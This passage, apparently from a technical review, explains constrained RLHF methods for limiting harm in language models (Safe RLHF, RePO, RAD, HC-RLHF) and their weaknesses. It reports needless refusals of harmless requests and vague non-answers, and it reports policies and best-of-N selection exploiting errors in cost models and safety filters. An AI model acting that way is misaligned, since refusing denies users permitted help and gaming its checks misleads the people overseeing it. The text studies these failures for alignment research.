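The evidence on alarms and prompts applies only partly to automatic filters. A tired nurse can ignore an alarm, and a tired programmer can approve a prompt without reading it. An automatic filter works without anyone's attention, so people can defeat it only by switching it off, adding exceptions or using another system. They are more likely to do so if refusals delay their work. Anthropic's 25 per cent figure comes from users whose usual alternative was to answer prompts by hand. An engineer choosing between a setting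 that blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless commands and one that blocks 0.4 per cent would need to know how many more users would turn off the stricter filter, which that figure doesn't show.

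## Harm limits learned from human judgements in language models

Language models sometimes write harmful responses. Learned constraints on text usually come from people's judgements instead of their movements. People read responses and say which are harmful, and developers fit a cost function to those judgements and limit the cost. The true constraint is harder to identify than a car's minimum gap, because people often disagree about what is harmful.

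### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people prefer. A single preference can mix two questions. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request more closely, but a refusal is less harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore asked for two separate judgements. Their method has four steps:

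1. Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They compare responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.
4. The Lagrangian method trains the language model to earn reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

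The cost model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a cost $C(x,y)$. It predicts that people will judge $y$ more harmful than $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y)-C(x,y'))}} .$$

If two responses have costs of 3 and 1, the modelled probability that a person judges the first more harmful is 0.88. Costs of 103 and 101 give the same probability, so comparisons alone can't determine which costs count as harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore use the safety labels, treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. A positive cost then means harmful and a negative cost means safe.

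The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, collecting new responses and judgements in each round. On a set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53 per cent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Helpfulness ratings also rose. For comparison, the researchers trained versions with a fixed penalty on predicted harm, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluation, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

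Asking about safety and helpfulness separately made crowdworkers' judgements slightly more consistent. They agreed with each other 67 per cent of the time on safety and 69 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched people's harmlessness comparisons 70 per cent of the time and their safety labels 86 per cent.

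### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost over prompts and responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many earlier studies relax the constraint in the same way.

A limit on average cost is weaker here than in an ordinary CMDP, where costs are never negative and a safe step can't cancel a violation. The cost model gives safe responses negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, for an average of −2.5. The model therefore meets a limit of zero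 although half of its responses are harmful. If each safe response had a cost of −12.5 and each harmful one a cost of 5, up to 71 per cent of responses could be harmful within the same limit.

The average harm score also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the limit is zero and a model's responses score −8 on innocent prompts and 10 on dangerous ones. If half the prompts are dangerous, the average is 1 and the model fails. If only a tenth are dangerous, the average is −6.2 and the model passes, even though it responds to each dangerous prompt in the same way.

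Peng and colleagues stop negative costs from offsetting positive ones by replacing $C$ with the larger of $C$ and zero. The average of this quantity is zero only if no response has a positive cost, for the same reason that a zero budget turns an ordinary constraint into a hard one. For responses that the cost model scores as safe, their method, RePO, trains the policy only to increase reward. For the others, it also penalizes cost, with a weight that can grow up to a fixed cap but never falls.

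A language model normally gives every sequence of words some small probability, so RePO can reduce the violations but can't rule them out. The table shows how much it reduced them in two small models. Safe RLHF is the method of Dai and colleagues. The last column gives the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Model and training | Average cost | Unsafe, by the cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
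|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 56% | 76% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9% | 49% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 4% | 28% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.5 | 58% | 78% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23% | 54% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 9% | 31% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the second model's average cost was well below zero, but the cost model still scored 23 per cent of its responses as unsafe. The Alpaca rows are better evidence for RePO, because the two average costs are close and the unsafe share still fell by more than half. Even that comparison isn't fully controlled, because Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already trained and published.

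Another approach limits the whole distribution of costs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present RAD, which sorts the costs of the trained model's responses and the starting model's responses from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It then adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. An engineer can give more weight to the highest costs, for example by counting only the worst share of responses, as CVaR does.

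The experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters and three random seeds for each training method. Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 on average cost left 7 per cent of responses unsafe according to the cost model, compared with 45 per cent before safety training. The CVaR version of RAD left 3 per cent unsafe despite a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a lower average cost doesn't always mean fewer unsafe responses. However, the CVaR version was less helpful by the reward model's scores, and two other versions of RAD left 8 and 12 per cent of responses unsafe.

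RAD with equal weights doesn't fully prevent compensation, because it adds up the improvements without subtracting the losses at ranks that get worse. Suppose every response of the starting model has a cost of zero. If training lowers half of the costs to −40 and raises the other half to 15, the total improvement is 20, which meets the requirement of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. They state that the risk is certain to fall by the required amount only if no rank gets worse, and they expect training to come close to meeting that condition. The CVaR version would reject this model because its highest costs have risen.

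On a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 per cent of the prompts and more harmful on 25 per cent, with ties on the rest. This gap of 4 percentage points is smaller than the variation in these shares between seeds, which was about 7 points, so the advantage measured by the cost model nearly disappeared under a different judge.

### A safety test before release

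None of these training methods shows that the finished model meets its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test with a stated probability of error. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model for reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below the limit $\tau$.
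3. Let the trained model respond to the $m$ test prompts, and score its responses with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true average cost. Return the model if the bound is at most $\tau$, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If the test scores have mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound is

$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of error and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of $\tau$, which is correct only for a limit of zero.)

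Suppose the limit is zero, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. With 100 test prompts the bound is 0.29, so the model fails. With 400 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound is −0.36, so the model passes.

The second step needs a larger margin than the fourth, because training tends to select a model whose cost is underestimated on the training prompts. The estimate on the test prompts doesn't have this bias, because those prompts weren't used in training.

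The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure either returns nothing or returns a model whose true average cost is within the limit. The average is over prompts from the same distribution as the test set, and the cost is the learned cost model's score. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent and that their average score is normally distributed. Normality is a good approximation for large test sets. If the scores have a known range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without assuming normality.

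The guarantee therefore doesn't cover real harm. If the cost model gives dangerous medical advice a cost of −10, testing on more prompts won't correct that score. The guarantee doesn't cover single responses either. In the example with 400 prompts, the model would pass even though about 46 per cent of its responses would have a positive cost if the scores were normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can weaken when users' prompts change, for instance when dangerous prompts become more common.

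The probability $\delta$ applies to the whole procedure, not to the models it returns. Suppose training always produces a model whose average cost is slightly above the limit. About 10 per cent of these models pass the test by chance, and every model the procedure returns is over the limit. A developer who trains and tests ten such models, each on fresh prompts, has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one false pass. The theorem covers one attempt, so a developer who plans several has to divide $\delta$ among them.

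The limit is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point of the cost scale. Adding the same number to every cost would not change how well the cost model fits the comparisons, but it could change which models pass. In the later RAD experiments, Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on comparisons and found that the starting model's average cost was about zero. That model would have nearly met a limit of zero before any safety training. RAD avoids part of this problem by comparing the trained model with the starting model, so a number added to every cost cancels out.

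Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF's guarantee in 30 trials with a harm limit of zero and $\delta=0.1$. None of the returned models exceeded the limit on a large set of new prompts. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 trials would all succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

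They also trained one model with each method at each of five limits from 0 down to −12. The Safe RLHF models exceeded the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, while the HC-RLHF models met all five. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This suggests that the improvement is not limited to the learned cost, but 100 prompts are too few to establish that.

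To test for harm as people judge it, people would have to label the held-out responses. If they found nothing harmful in 299 randomly chosen responses, the developer could say with 95 per cent confidence that people would label less than 1 per cent of responses to such prompts harmful. Human labelling costs much more than running a cost model, but errors in the cost model don't affect the result.

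### Optimising against the cost model's mistakes

Training can remove the harmful responses that the cost model detects and leave the ones it misses. Suppose 53 per cent of a model's responses are harmful before training, and the cost model misses 14 per cent of these. If training replaces all the harmful responses it detects with safe ones, about 7 per cent of responses are still harmful, and the cost model scores them all as safe. Dai and colleagues measured a lower rate, 2.45 per cent, probably in part because each round collected human judgements on the newest model's responses. Repeated rounds of ICRL helped the simulated four-legged robot in a similar way.

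Results from the training cost model can therefore look better than those from an independent judge. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, Safe RLHF reduced the share of Alpaca's responses judged unsafe by 47 percentage points according to the cost model, but by 27 according to GPT-4. The gap doesn't measure over-optimisation exactly, because the two judges scored partly different prompts and GPT-4 was stricter from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the growth of such errors under optimisation among the field's most important open problems.

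Optimisation can also happen after training, when a system generates several responses and chooses one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that trades off reward against cost at this stage, without changing the language model. A simpler method generates $N$ responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study how often this method returns an unsafe response that passed the filter.

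Suppose 1 per cent of a model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher learned reward than any safe response. A system that picks the highest-reward response that passes the filter will return an unsafe one whenever it generates at least one of these. As with a small risk repeated at every step, the probability of this grows quickly, from 63 per cent for 100 responses to 99 per cent for 500, even though the filter's error rate stays the same.

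Choosing the response with the highest learned reward can favour unsafe responses that pass the safety filter, even if their reward is no higher on average. In a simulation, 39 per cent of responses were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe responses had a lower true reward, but the errors in their learned reward were five times as large. When the system generated one response at a time, about 2 per cent of those that passed were unsafe. When it chose the best of 8,192, the response was almost always unsafe, because with so many candidates the highest learned reward nearly always came from a large error.

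Wachi and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests with an open language model. They filtered the responses with one classifier and measured safety with another, from the HarmBench benchmark, though they don't treat its labels as the truth. Without any ranking, 9.1 per cent of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe by that measure. Choosing the best of 256 responses raised this to 13.4 per cent with one reward model and lowered it to 6.8 per cent with another.

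The second reward model did better because it ranked safe responses higher. For 1.6 per cent of the returned responses, every candidate that passed the filter was unsafe, so the ranking made no difference. For another 11.7 per cent with the first reward model and 5.3 per cent with the second, a safe candidate was available but an unsafe one outranked it. A developer therefore can't predict the final rate of unsafe responses from the filter's accuracy alone.

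One remedy is to select less aggressively. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share among responses that pass the filter, and $p$ the unsafe share after selection. Wachi and colleagues prove that

$$|p-\kappa|\le\sqrt{(K-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

where $K$ measures how strongly the selection favours some responses over others and equals 1 if it favours none. With $\kappa=0.025$ and $K=2$, the unsafe share after selection is at most 18 per cent, however many responses the system generates. That is still seven times the original share, and the method can't remove the unsafe responses that the filter let through. With the better reward model, a cautious selection rule based on this idea returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time, more than the 6.8 per cent from simply taking the highest reward.

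Another remedy is to measure uncertainty in the learned score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that trains several reward models, or uses a lower confidence bound on the reward, so that a policy gains less from uncertain scores. For a cost model, the cautious choice is an upper bound on the cost. Suppose five cost models score a response at −3, −2, −4, −3 and 6. The average, −1.2, meets a limit of zero, but the average plus one sample standard deviation is 2.9, which exceeds it.

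The safety margin in HC-RLHF depends on how much one cost model's scores vary between responses, not on how much several cost models disagree about the same response. Such disagreement, as with UNISafe's networks, can reveal a lack of data but not a mistake that all the models share.

### Needless refusals and disputed labels

A language model can lower its cost by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The cost model can encourage this because crowdworkers also compare pairs of safe responses, and the cost model learns to give one response in each pair a higher cost. When the limit applies to the average cost, making an already safe response more cautious lowers the average, so a harmful response elsewhere can still fit within the limit. RePO removes this incentive for responses that the cost model already scores as safe, but it still penalizes a harmless response that the cost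 model wrongly scores as harmful.

The main results for Safe RLHF, RePO, RAD and HC-RLHF measure helpfulness by learned reward or preferences between responses, neither of which counts needless refusals. A model could refuse more harmless requests and still raise its average reward by answering the rest better. The rates Wachi and colleagues report also exclude cases in which no response passed the filter, so they don't show how often a user would have received nothing.

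Researchers measure needless refusals with harmless prompts that look harmful, and the result depends on what they count as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a response as compliant if it gives the requested information or addresses the user's intent through reasoning, explanation or a hypothetical case. A response that seems helpful but withholds the core information counts as a refusal. Suppose a model fully answers 70 of 100 harmless prompts, openly refuses 10 and gives vague advice on 20. Its refusal rate is 30 per cent under these instructions, but 10 per cent if raters count only open refusals.

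The study compared models trained on different kinds of refusal. Models trained on refusals that gave only the reasons, without saying that they were refusing, complied with more of the harmless prompts. The main trends held when GPT-5.1 was used as a second judge.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines needless refusal and harmful compliance in open-weight models. It uses two judge models from different families, because a judge's training may have biased its view of safety, and analyses where they disagree. It warns that judges can differ systematically over borderline responses, and that public test sets may contain labelling errors and culturally specific assumptions. Both error rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts and on where people use the model.

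The measured harm rate can depend on how disagreements between judges are handled. Suppose two judges read 1,000 responses. Both flag the same 40 as harmful, the first alone flags another 20, and the second alone flags another 60. The harm rate is 4 per cent if both judges must agree and 12 per cent if one flag is enough. A developer who changes the judge or the rule between two versions of a model can therefore report a large change in safety even if the responses are the same.
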